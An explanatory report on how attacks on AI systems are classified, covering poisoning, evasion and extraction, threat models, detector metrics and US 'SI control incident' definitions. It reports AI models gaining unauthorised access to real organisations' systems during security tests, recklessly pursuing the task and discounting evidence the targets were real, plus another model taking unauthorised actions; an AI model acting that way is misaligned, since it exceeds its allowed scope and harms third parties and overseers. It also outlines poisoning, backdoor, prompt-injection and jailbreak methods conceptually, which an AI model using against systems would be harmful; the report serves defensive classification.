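# Securing AI systems and using AI for cyber defence: how poisoning, evasion and extraction attacks are classified

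## Machine learning and the security properties an attacker can break

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a system learns from data, and of defences against them. In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), an algorithm works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. Spam filters, face recognition, chatbots and much of the software that monitors company networks for intruders use machine learning.

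*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for such attacks. A draft successor with the same title (Hamin, 2026) is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft concentrates on AI systems that act on their own. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) where the 2025 edition uses "AI", because the US administration has officially called all artificial intelligence by that name since September 2026.

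### Models, training and use

A model is a mathematical function, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write as h_θ(x) in *SoK*. The input x is usually a list of numbers that describe some object, and the parameters θ are numbers that determine what the function does with any input. One example in the paper is a detector for malware (malicious software), which takes a description of a program file and outputs whether the file is malware.

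In the training stage, developers gather training data, in this case program files already labelled as malicious or harmless, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the difference between the model's outputs and those labels. The developers then try the model on test data, a separate set of files not used in training, because a model can memorise its training examples and still do badly on new ones.

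In the deployment stage, the model processes inputs from the outside world. Its parameters usually stay fixed, but some systems keep learning from the data they process, so their training and deployment stages are not clearly separate.

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Most classifiers also return a confidence score for each category, such as 0.93 for "malicious" and 0.07 for "harmless". The operator picks a threshold, and the system raises an alarm only when the score for "malicious" exceeds it. A high threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more malware. It also means that an attacker does not need the model to classify a file as harmless. Papernot and colleagues point out that lowering the model's confidence may be enough to keep an intrusion detector from raising an alarm.

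Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's parameters, but they can often send it inputs and read its outputs, for instance through a paid cloud service. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability query access. An outsider learns less about the model from a label alone than from a full set of confidence scores.

A large language model (LLM) generates text. It learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled writing, typically by predicting a missing part from the rest, and developers then train it further for particular tasks. Its input often combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and perhaps a web page or document that the application has fetched. The model receives all of this as one body of text, although the people who wrote the parts deserve very different degrees of trust.

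An agent is software that takes its own steps towards a goal someone else has set. Most current agents consist of an LLM plus tools, such as a web browser or a command line. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from January 2026, describes them as able to plan and take autonomous actions that affect real systems. Anyone who can steer an agent's output can therefore steer its actions.

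### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists traditionally classify harm to information by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. US law, as reproduced in NIST's *information security* glossary entry, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability as ensuring timely and reliable access. All three properties apply to machine learning, but the meaning of each changes somewhat.

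Confidentiality here covers both the model, whose parameters and design may be valuable intellectual property, and the training data, which may include patients' medical records. An attacker has to get past access controls to read a conventional database, but can learn a model's secrets from its answers to legitimate queries. Vassilev and colleagues note that this can happen even when cryptography kept the data confidential throughout training. They group all these attacks under "privacy", as machine-learning researchers usually do, so NIST's taxonomy counts the theft of a company's model as a "privacy compromise" even if it exposes nobody's personal data.

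An integrity violation against a model is an attack that makes it produce outputs that suit the attacker. The statutory definition fits such attacks a little awkwardly. For example, a malware author may rewrite a malicious file until the detector passes it. The detector's verdict has then lost its integrity, although nobody has tampered with the detector or any record on the defender's machines, and the author was free to edit the file.

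Availability is the security property that applies least neatly to machine learning. Papernot and colleagues call it ill defined for a model in isolation, since a function cannot be out of service. The system around the model can be, if an attacker slows it down or floods it with requests. They also count attacks that make a model's outputs too poor or too erratic to use, which overlap with attacks on integrity. For example, a malware detector that flags every file is useless even though it is still running. Of the main classes of attack, poisoning (corrupting what a model learns) and evasion (deceiving a trained model) chiefly threaten integrity, while extraction (taking the model or its training data) threatens confidentiality.

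### Flaws with no faulty line

An AI system contains plenty of conventional software, which has its own vulnerabilities, but the flaws in the learned part have a different origin. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that common software vulnerabilities tend to result from isolated mistakes, such as a failure to check input data or a badly configured access control. Once someone finds the mistake, a small change to the code often removes it.

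*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on Android malware. The researchers trained a classifier on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's official store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets. It scored well, but one of the five features that counted most towards a verdict of "harmless" was the web address play.google.com. The classifier had learned, in part, to tell which store an app came from. When the researchers repeated the experiment with malicious apps that also came from Google's store, the share of malware caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%.

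The learning algorithm worked as its programmers intended and found patterns that separate two sets of files, so there is no bug to find. The flaw is in the choice of files, and its effect on the model is spread across many parameters. Fixing it requires collecting better data and retraining, and the new model may still rely on some other accidental pattern.

Testing catches less of this than one might hope, for a reason that Papernot and colleagues draw from learning theory. Training typically minimises the average error over the n examples:

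(1/n) × [error on example 1 + … + error on example n]

Training and testing both measure a model's average performance, on separate examples drawn in the same way. Inputs that almost never occur barely affect either average, so a model can score close to 100% and still be wrong across a region of unusual inputs. This hardly matters with ordinary users, who seldom supply such inputs. But an attacker searches for them, and the mix of inputs then no longer matches the one used in the test.

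*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) attributes the difficulty of explaining and validating AI to its behaviour coming from data. Source code is meant for people to read, but a long list of parameter values does not show which ones to change. Sinha and colleagues conclude that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. Vassilev and colleagues compare machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. The widely used learning algorithms have no such proofs, and engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

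Conventional systems can also have flaws that are hard to fix. Sinha and colleagues give two examples: Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that has no general fix, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system for routing internet traffic that is too entrenched to replace. Security engineers manage both by blocking known exploits and adding further layers of defence, and anyone who runs a flawed model can do the same. Attackers can also combine conventional flaws with flaws in a model. *Threat Modeling for AI* describes how an ordinary code-injection bug could let an attacker alter what reaches a model, and so plant instructions for it to follow.

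A learned flaw can also cause harm without an attacker, as when a model makes a mistake. This is not a security attack, although the damage may look identical at first. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported in November 2026 that NIST is considering guidance in two parts, one covering cybersecurity incidents and the other covering misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

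### Measuring a detector

To say how much an attack has damaged a model, one needs figures from before the attack. Suppose a malware detector examines 1,000,000 files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A day's work then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
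| Harmless files | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| All files | 1,989 | 998,011 | 1,000,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags, 999 out of 999,000, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, 990 out of 1,989, or about 49.8%. Accuracy is the share of all files that the detector classifies correctly, 998,991 out of 1,000,000, or about 99.90%.

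Accuracy is the most familiar of the four, but it is nearly useless for this job. A program that never flagged anything would be right about all 999,000 harmless files, which is nine more correct verdicts than the real detector gives. If an attack cut the detection rate from 99% to 90%, the malware getting through would rise from 10 files a day to 100, but accuracy would fall only from 99.90% to 99.89%. Arp and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in their app-market experiment, where the classifier lost about an eighth of its detection rate while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. They recommend precision and recall for rare events such as attacks.

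Precision is low because the 0.1% false positive rate applies to 999,000 harmless files, producing about as many false alarms as there are correct detections. Catching all 1,000 malicious files would raise precision only to 50.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 91%.

This is the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging an alarm without considering how common the threat is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them affected by two intrusions. Even a system that detected every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the malware detector's rate, only about 2% would be real. Precision therefore depends on the traffic as much as on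 the detector, and precision measured on a test set with a high proportion of malware is a poor guide to precision on an ordinary working day.

Axelsson also estimated that human operators will tolerate false alarms until they make up half of all alarms, which is almost exactly the malware detector's proportion. He thought even that limit generous, since most operators would by then have stopped believing the device. His evidence came from power stations, paper mills and ships, and he knew of no experiments on the question in computer security, so the threshold is an informed guess. It is still plausible that operators stop believing a detector that raises too many false alarms, and this gives an attacker a second way to defeat it, by triggering so many false alarms that operators miss or ignore the true ones.

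All these figures describe how the detector performs when nobody is trying to fool it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), using a definition from an international standard, defines reliability as a system performing as expected for a given time and under given conditions. In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi define trust as handing a system a task with little or no supervision of how it carries the task out, and they argue that nobody should yet trust an AI defender in this way.

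## Deciding whether AI is the target, the defender or the attacker's tool

In a security incident, an AI system can be the attacker's target, part of the defence, or a tool the attacker uses. Whoever classifies the incident has to identify the AI's role first, because poisoning, evasion and extraction describe only attacks on AI and don't cover, for example, a fraudulent email that a chatbot wrote.

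### The three roles and their official names

The usual European names for these roles come from *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a report by the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA). "Cybersecurity for AI" means protecting models, their data and the computers they run on. "AI to support cybersecurity" means using AI for defence, for example to scan email or analyse malware. "Malicious use of AI" means using it to attack, for example to crack passwords or run fake social media accounts.

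ENISA calls these three categories "dimensions", and they work better for mapping a field than for sorting incidents. Its "malicious use" includes attacks that subvert someone else's AI system as well as traditional attacks that AI makes more effective, so a poisoned model falls under both "malicious use" and "cybersecurity for AI". "Cybersecurity for AI" also covers natural changes in a model's data, which involve no attacker. *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) still used all three names in advising the agency on its work.

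*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), is NIST's equivalent. It applies NIST's general framework for managing cyber risk to AI and divides the subject into three areas. Secure covers protecting AI systems, including their supply chains and the other systems they depend on. Defend covers using AI in cyber defence and the difficulties that brings. Thwart covers building resilience against attacks that use AI.

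All three names describe something a defender does, which makes them easier to apply than ENISA's. An attack on a company's model falls under Secure, and an attack that merely uses AI falls under Thwart. The areas still overlap, and NIST draws them as three intersecting circles. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the profile, said in NIST's announcement that every organisation will eventually have to deal with all three.

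The profile is unfinished. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. It had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST warns that the text may change significantly. The vocabulary may be among the changes, since *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists a call for a consistent AI taxonomy among the themes of a January meeting about the draft.

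The "SI" in the page's new title stands for "super intelligence". An executive order requires US agencies to use this term in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The official term implies no particular level of skill, although "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means AI far beyond human ability. NIST's page applies the official term both to systems that generate text and images and to security products with basic machine learning, so it covers ordinary spam filters.

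### Adversarial AI and offensive AI

Researchers often use two terms for the attacker's side. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (2025) uses "adversarial AI" for attacks that target AI and "offensive AI" for attacks that use AI against any target. One attack can be both. If a criminal uses a language model to rewrite malware until it gets past a company's AI-based detector, the language model is offensive AI and the detector is the target of adversarial AI.

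The word "adversarial" needs care, because Megas and colleagues use "adversarial use of AI" to mean attackers' use of AI, which is offensive AI. The security company Sophos uses the plainer terms "malicious use of AI" and "malicious targeting of AI" in a scheme it intends as a first sorting step before more detailed ones. ENISA defines "malicious use" more broadly, to cover both of Sophos's categories. A count of "adversarial AI incidents" or "malicious uses of AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose definition was used.

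### Three questions to ask

It is safer to ignore the labels at first and ask three questions about the incident.

AI is a target if the harmed asset is a model, its training data or the correctness of its outputs. If the asset is a bank account or a customer database, AI may have had another role or none.

Whether an AI system is a defender's tool or an attacker's depends on who controls it, because the same software can serve either. One organisation told ENISA (2026) that it used to identify about 80 catalogued software vulnerabilities a quarter. In early 2026 it was identifying close to 500 a quarter, and with the newest AI tools, about 500 a day. An owner who finds flaws this way can repair them, but an attacker with the same tools can use the flaws to break in.

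Whether an attack exploits learned behaviour or ordinary software separates AI security from conventional cybersecurity. It also largely determines the repair, since a learned flaw has no faulty line of code to correct.

Applied to five simple cases, the questions give these answers:

| Example | Asset harmed | Who controls the AI | What the attacker exploits | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen cloud password exposes a model's weights (its parameters) | The model | Its owner | Ordinary access control | Secure |
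| An attacker poisons a spam filter | The filter's verdicts | The defender | Learned behaviour | Secure |
| A criminal sends a phishing email written by AI | The recipient's account | The attacker | A person's trust | Thwart |
| An AI tool triages security alerts | None | The defender | Nothing | Defend |
| An attacker deceives the triage tool | The tool's verdicts and the network it guards | The defender | Learned behaviour | Secure and Defend |

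People most easily mislabel the case in which someone takes a model using a stolen password. The owner may be harmed as badly as if someone had copied the model through thousands of queries. But the thief did not need to know anything about machine learning, and the same password would have exposed a payroll file. The remedy is to revoke the password and strengthen the login. Limits on how often outsiders may query the model would not have prevented the theft.

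It helps to imagine replacing the model with an ordinary program, such as a filter that uses a hand-written list of banned words. The password theft would still work, but poisoning would not, because the mail the filter receives does not change the list. This check is less decisive for evasion, since spammers could also get round the list by misspelling words. Some attacks, like the earlier code-injection example, need both a weakness in the model and a weakness in ordinary software. Analysts should record both, because fixing one leaves the other in place.

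With the phishing email, "control" means deciding what the AI does. The attacker may well have used a commercial chatbot that runs on another company's computers, but the attacker chose the task. If the attacker had to trick the chatbot into doing something it normally refuses to do, the chatbot's provider was also attacked, and that attack belongs under Secure. The recipient still has to deal with a deceptive email, but the attack hasn't compromised any AI the recipient owns.

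Triage here means sorting alerts by urgency. Megas and colleagues give it as a typical defensive use of AI because security teams receive far more alerts than they can read. The example involves no attack, but it belongs in the classification because the tool's owner still has to find out whether it works, and because others may later have reasons to make it fail.

When someone deceives the triage tool, the incident falls into two areas. It is an attack on a model, so it needs the tests for attacks on models. It also disables a defence, so the damage may include every intrusion that the tool then ranked as harmless. Megas and colleagues cover this under Defend as well as Secure, and advise protecting defensive AI against manipulation through human checks and thresholds for when an output is reliable enough to act on. The spam filter also belongs under both if its job is to stop malicious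 email and not just advertising. If the attacker used AI to work out how to deceive the tool, Thwart applies too.

Some harm fits none of the three areas well. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shut down their vulnerability reporting scheme in January 2026 because they could not cope with the volume and noise of the reports. ENISA describes this as part of a wider flood of AI-generated reports, many of them superficial or poorly checked. People were using AI for what was supposed to be defence but used up the defenders' time, and it would be a stretch to call this an attack.

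### When the AI itself originates the harm

The three questions assume an attacker, or at least someone who wanted the harm, but an agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. US guidance has called this an "SI control incident" since October 2026. The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

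An event must meet two conditions to fit the definition. The agent must take significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning that neither its operator nor an adversary directed them. Those actions must also compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. An event that came close to fitting the definition, or created an imminent risk of doing so, is a "near-miss".

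Suppose an agent sends confidential files to a stranger. If the stranger planted an instruction in a web page the agent read, this is prompt injection, and the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed. They treat actions caused by a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. Both are attacks on an AI system. If nobody directed the agent to send the files, and doing so broke its operator's rules, it is a control incident. The outcome is the same in either case, so only an investigation of the agent's inputs and training can distinguish an attack from a control incident.

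The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI is the source, from a conventional cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' other examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised movement of machinery.

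Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that three models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models had been told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had also been told that they had no internet access, which was untrue because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth.

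For the organisations that were attacked, these were ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and defending against a human intruder would have required much the same measures. For Anthropic they look like control incidents, though this is debatable. The operator had told the models to attack something and had set no explicit limits on where they could search. But it had not told them to attack real companies, and the statement that there was no internet access implied that they should not. The agencies' examples also include the exploitation of a misconfiguration caused by human error, so the incidents still fit the definition despite Anthropic's mistake.

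In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). In September it concluded instead that the models had been misaligned. They had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed the most serious case and made it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, the model's behaviour did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous.

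The classification is the same on either account, because the agencies' definition depends on what someone had directed the agent to do and the limits it crossed, not on the model's motives or beliefs. This helps responders, who need a category within hours, whereas Anthropic's fuller explanation took more than a month.

A model can also take unauthorised actions without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions.

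### What a wrong category costs

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems or using AI to protect other systems, and confusing the two can be expensive. Suppose a company runs its own customer-service chatbot and buys an "AI security platform" that uses machine learning to detect intruders on its network. The purchase belongs under Defend. Even if the product works well, it may do nothing to stop someone from poisoning the chatbot's training data or copying the chatbot through its public interface. The company also has a second model to protect. A buyer should first ask the seller which models the product protects and against which attacks.

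An organisation that chooses the wrong category can also do work in the wrong order. For each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's framework, Megas and colleagues propose a priority from 1 to 3 in each area. Understanding legal and contractual duties has priority 1 under Defend, where AI tools handle logs and other sensitive data, but priority 3 under Secure and Thwart. Setting the organisation's tolerance for risk has priority 1 under Thwart and 2 under the others. They describe these rankings as subjective, and a priority of 3 does not mean an outcome is unimportant. But a company that treats its new alert-triage tool only as a system to secure could easily leave the privacy questions until last.

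Confusing Thwart with Secure can lead a company to respond to reports of AI-enabled attacks by hardening its own models, which addresses a different threat. Attackers who use AI often exploit ordinary flaws, only faster. ENISA cites industry research in which attackers were able to exploit a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of its disclosure, and its advice relies heavily on established measures such as patching quickly and segmenting networks.

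How responders classify an incident affects where they look for its cause. Responders who mistake a control incident for an attack will search for an intruder who does not exist while similar agents keep running. If they mistake a prompt injection for a control incident, they may retrain or restrict the agent but leave the attacker's text where the next agent will read it. The distinction may soon have legal consequences too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, written by a lawyer who contributes to NIST's AI consortium, predicts that the agencies' definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that parties demand in lawsuits. A company whose insurance policy covers "cybersecurity incidents" should check whether that includes an unauthorised payment by its own agent.

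## Describing an attack by its stage, goal, access and knowledge

Once analysts have established that someone attacked an AI system, they can describe the attack in a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. If the description is specific enough, they can usually use it to classify the attack. Developers can also write threat models in advance for attackers they expect.

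### The Berkeley scheme

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, described attacks along three axes, with a network intrusion detector as their example.

Influence describes whether an attack affects training. A causative attack alters what the model learns through its training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the existing model, for instance by probing it. Security violation describes the harm. An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes unusable. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which focus on one input or a handful, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any input of a broad kind will do.

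Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, extended the scheme and pointed out that the axes are independent, which gives at least eight classes (2 × 2 × 2). Their examples involve a spam filter that learns from the mail it receives:

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: the victim loses real mail |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | The spammer first sends harmless messages containing the words of a planned spam message, so that the filter learns to accept them | The attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
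| Exploratory | The spammer swaps telltale words for less common synonyms | The attacker sends spam under the victim's address, and bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

Each of these can be targeted or indiscriminate. An attacker who trains the filter to block ordinary mail may want to stop one message, such as a customer's order sent to a competitor, or to make the whole inbox useless.

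In one example of a causative integrity attack, a hypothetical spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first trains the filter on "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that registers only which words occur cannot distinguish the two messages.

The exploratory availability example is a little strained, because the bounces and complaints really aren't spam, so the filter makes no mistake. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this kind on the learning part of a system, and suspected that an attacker with no influence over training has easier ways to deny service. They suggested that an attacker could send so many images that analysing them delays the mail. Researchers have since developed similar attacks on neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. Vassilev and colleagues call them energy-latency attacks.

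The meaning of "availability" changed between the two papers. In the 2006 paper, an availability attack caused many errors, both missed intrusions and false alarms. In the 2010 paper, it worked mainly through false alarms, and attacks that caused missed intrusions were classed as integrity attacks.

Later researchers mostly use "poisoning", "evasion" and "extraction" instead of "causative" and "exploratory". *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* defines poisoning as a causative attack that injects specially crafted examples into the training data. "Exploratory" has no such close equivalent because it covers both evasion and extraction.

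### Adding secrets to the scheme

Barreno and colleagues knew that attackers probe models for information, but did not list the loss of secrets as a separate type of violation. Huang, Joseph and colleagues added it in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011, not the NIST report of the same title). They called it a privacy violation, in which the attacker uses a model's responses to infer confidential information from its training data. Their definition refers to the secrecy or privacy of the system's users, so it fits the leak of a patient's record better than the theft of a company's model.

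In 2016, Papernot and colleagues classified attackers' goals by adding privacy to the traditional security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They noted that the four properties fall into two pairs. Attacks on integrity and availability both act on a model's outputs and use much the same methods, while attacks on confidentiality and privacy both extract information about the model or its data. An analyst can therefore expect more trouble telling an integrity attack from an availability attack than telling either from a confidentiality attack.

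They also widened the description from the learning algorithm to the whole path that data take through a system. In a driverless car, a camera photographs a road sign, software converts the picture into numbers, the model classifies it, and the car brakes. An attacker who can edit the numbers has far more control than one who can only put a sticker on the sign, because the sticker's effect may not survive the camera. A threat model should specify where along this path the attacker can interfere.

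### Goals and capabilities in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The system is either predictive, such as a malware classifier, or generative, such as a chatbot. The attack can take place during training or deployment. The attacker's goal can be to break the system's availability, integrity or privacy.

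Attackers of generative systems may have a further goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. For example, a user may talk a chatbot into giving instructions that it normally refuses to give. This does not fit neatly under integrity as users understand it, because the person who receives the output wanted it.

Specificity is not one of the dimensions. It survives in the names of individual attacks, such as "targeted poisoning".

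An attacker of a predictive system may have up to six capabilities:

- Training data control: the attacker can insert or modify some of the training examples.
- Model control: the attacker can change the parameters. This can happen in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server.
- Testing data control: the attacker can alter inputs to the deployed model. ("Testing data" here means live inputs, not the files that developers hold back to check a model.)
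- Source code control: the attacker can change the learning algorithm or a software library that it relies on.
- Label limit: the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels.
- Query access: the attacker can submit inputs and read the outputs.

Unlike the other categories, the label limit restricts the attacker, who cannot choose the labels on the training data. It is common in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing service but antivirus tools determine whether it is labelled malicious. Poisoning under this restriction is called "clean-label" poisoning, and planting a backdoor this way typically takes more poisoned examples than when the attacker controls the labels.

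For generative systems the list has only four entries: training data control, model control and query access, which carry over, and resource control, which is new. An attacker with resource control can modify documents or web pages that the model will read while it runs, such as the web page with a planted instruction in the earlier example of an agent that leaks files.

A threat model should also specify how strong each of the attacker's capabilities is. In the 2018 version of their paper, Papernot and colleagues rank powers over training from weakest to strongest: reading the data, inserting examples, modifying existing ones, and corrupting the learning algorithm. NIST's taxonomy puts inserting and modifying under one heading, but the two can require different access. Anyone who can send an email may be able to insert an example into a spam filter's training data, whereas changing the stored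 examples usually takes a break-in or an insider. To work out who could do what, Papernot and colleagues consider the owners of the data, the providers who build the system, its users, and outsiders who can influence its inputs. Any of them may be trusted fully, partly or not at all.

The share of the data under the attacker's control matters too. Barreno and colleagues cite a theorem by Kearns and Li about an attacker with complete control over a fraction β of the training examples. In general, such an attacker can prevent a learner from reliably getting its error rate down to ε if

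β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10%, β is about 9.1%. This is a worst case, and real attackers may control far less or face limits on what they can insert. But the possible damage depends on how much of the training data an attacker controls, and a threat model that lists only "can poison the training data" omits that figure.

### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and the model's architecture (its internal structure). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

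Other researchers classify attackers' knowledge differently. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has some information about the model or its training data. An attacker who knows only the architecture would therefore be white-box by their definition but grey-box by NIST's. Barreno and colleagues assume that every attacker knows the learning algorithm, because security engineers traditionally avoid relying on the secrecy of a method. Even their least informed attacker would probably be grey-box in NIST's terms. It is safer to state what the attacker knows than to give only a label such as white-box.

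Knowledge is different from access. Someone may know every parameter of an openly published model and still have no way to change the copy that a bank runs. But knowledge makes an attacker's access more useful, for instance by letting them work out privately which altered input will succeed. Evaluators often assume a white-box attacker to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks are more practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

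How much an attacker knows rarely determines the class of attack. Researchers have demonstrated poisoning, evasion and membership inference both with full knowledge and with very little. That knowledge can also change during an attack, because someone who copies a model through queries may start with black-box knowledge and end with close to white-box knowledge.

### From the threat model to the class

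Suppose a company sells a malware detector and retrains it every month on files from a public sharing service. A criminal group wants the detector to pass its new ransomware, which encrypts victims' files and demands payment. The company might describe the threat like this:

- System: predictive.
- Stage: training.
- Goal: to break integrity, for one family of ransomware.
- Capability: the group can insert files but cannot choose their labels.
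- Knowledge: little beyond where the training files come from.

This is targeted, clean-label poisoning. If the company stopped training on the shared files, the group would have to pursue the same goal through evasion, by disguising the ransomware until the existing detector classified it as safe. If the group instead wanted to sell a copy of the detector, query access might be enough, and the attack would be model extraction.

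The same reasoning works for most attacks as a series of questions, which analysts should ask in this order:

1. Did the attacker change what the model learned, by tampering with its training data, labels, parameters or training code? If so, the attack is poisoning.
2. Did the attacker change an input so that an already trained model gave a wrong output? If so, it is evasion.
3. Did the attacker learn something secret from the outputs? If so, it is extraction, either of the model or of its training data.

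The order matters because poisoning can also involve changing an input. An attacker who plants a backdoor must later put the trigger into an input, and an analyst who looked at the input first might call this evasion and leave the backdoor in place. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and live inputs.

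The question about evasion specifies a wrong output because extraction also uses carefully chosen inputs, but to collect the answers the model would ordinarily give. An attacker trying to get a file past a model may also send hundreds of queries and learn a good deal about it, but those queries are preparation for evasion. Analysts should still go through all the questions after a "yes", in case the attacker did more than one thing. For example, a disguised spam message may first evade a filter that keeps learning and then poison it.

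| Class | Stage | Access needed | Property broken | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training or retraining | Some control over training data, parameters or training code | Integrity or availability | A general fall in performance or, if the attack is targeted, errors on particular inputs while overall figures hold steady |
| Evasion | Deployment | Ability to alter inputs, often with query access | Chiefly integrity | Wrong outputs on altered inputs, with unchanged results on the ordinary test set |
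| Extraction | Deployment | Query access | Confidentiality ("privacy" in NIST's taxonomy) | Normal outputs, perhaps with an unusual number or pattern of queries |

The signs of an attack are only clues to its type. Poisoning that targets availability usually does enough damage to show up in standard measures such as precision and recall, but a backdoor may barely affect them. Extraction may leave no trace outside the query log. Barreno and colleagues suggested treating a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary, where the model's output changes from one category to another, as a sign of systematic probing. The attacker could be probing to prepare an evasion or to copy the model.

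Some attacks are not poisoning, evasion or extraction. In an energy-latency attack, the model may still answer correctly, but too slowly or using too much energy. Stealing a model with a stolen password also falls outside these classes, because the thief learns nothing from the model's outputs. Prompt injection works by changing an input, but Vassilev and colleagues list it separately from evasion, under all four goals for generative systems.

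### Why stage and goal are separate

Attacks at the same stage can have different goals. Poisoning can break either integrity or availability, and in generative systems a backdoor can also break privacy. Query access can likewise be used for evasion, extraction or an energy-latency attack. Papernot and colleagues give the example of an attacker who manipulates what a driverless car sees. If the car misreads a sign and accelerates, the attack has broken integrity. If the car stops and blocks the motorway, the attack has denied service to everyone behind it, although the method may be almost identical.

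Barreno and colleagues express the separation mathematically by treating an attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H, which turns a training set X into a classifier f = H(X). The classifier then meets a set of inputs x, each with a true label y, and the defender's total cost is

Σ C(x, f(x), y)

where C is the cost of giving x the label f(x) when the right label is y. In an exploratory attack, the attacker can influence only the inputs x. In a causative attack, the attacker can also influence X, and therefore f itself. So the stage determines which parts of the sum the attacker can change.

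The attacker's goal determines the cost C. In an integrity attack, C is high for missed intrusions, and in an availability attack, it is high for false alarms. If the attack is targeted, C is high for only a few inputs. An attacker can pursue any of these goals at either stage. The sum does not cover extraction, because a leaked record is not a misclassification. Huang and colleagues discussed privacy violations separately, as qualitatively different from other violations.

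*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by the direction of their effect between data and models. Poisoning runs from data to model, training-data extraction from model to data, and model extraction from model to model. Other attacks, such as removing a watermark from an image, run from data to data. This classification helps trace how one attack assists another, as when poisoning makes a model more vulnerable to membership inference.

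But Wang and Luan also group jailbreaks with poisoning, because both run from data to model, even though the two may need different repairs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety restrictions. Retraining on clean data may remove a poisoned behaviour, but a jailbreak does not depend on tampered training data, so the same prompt might work just as well on the retrained model.

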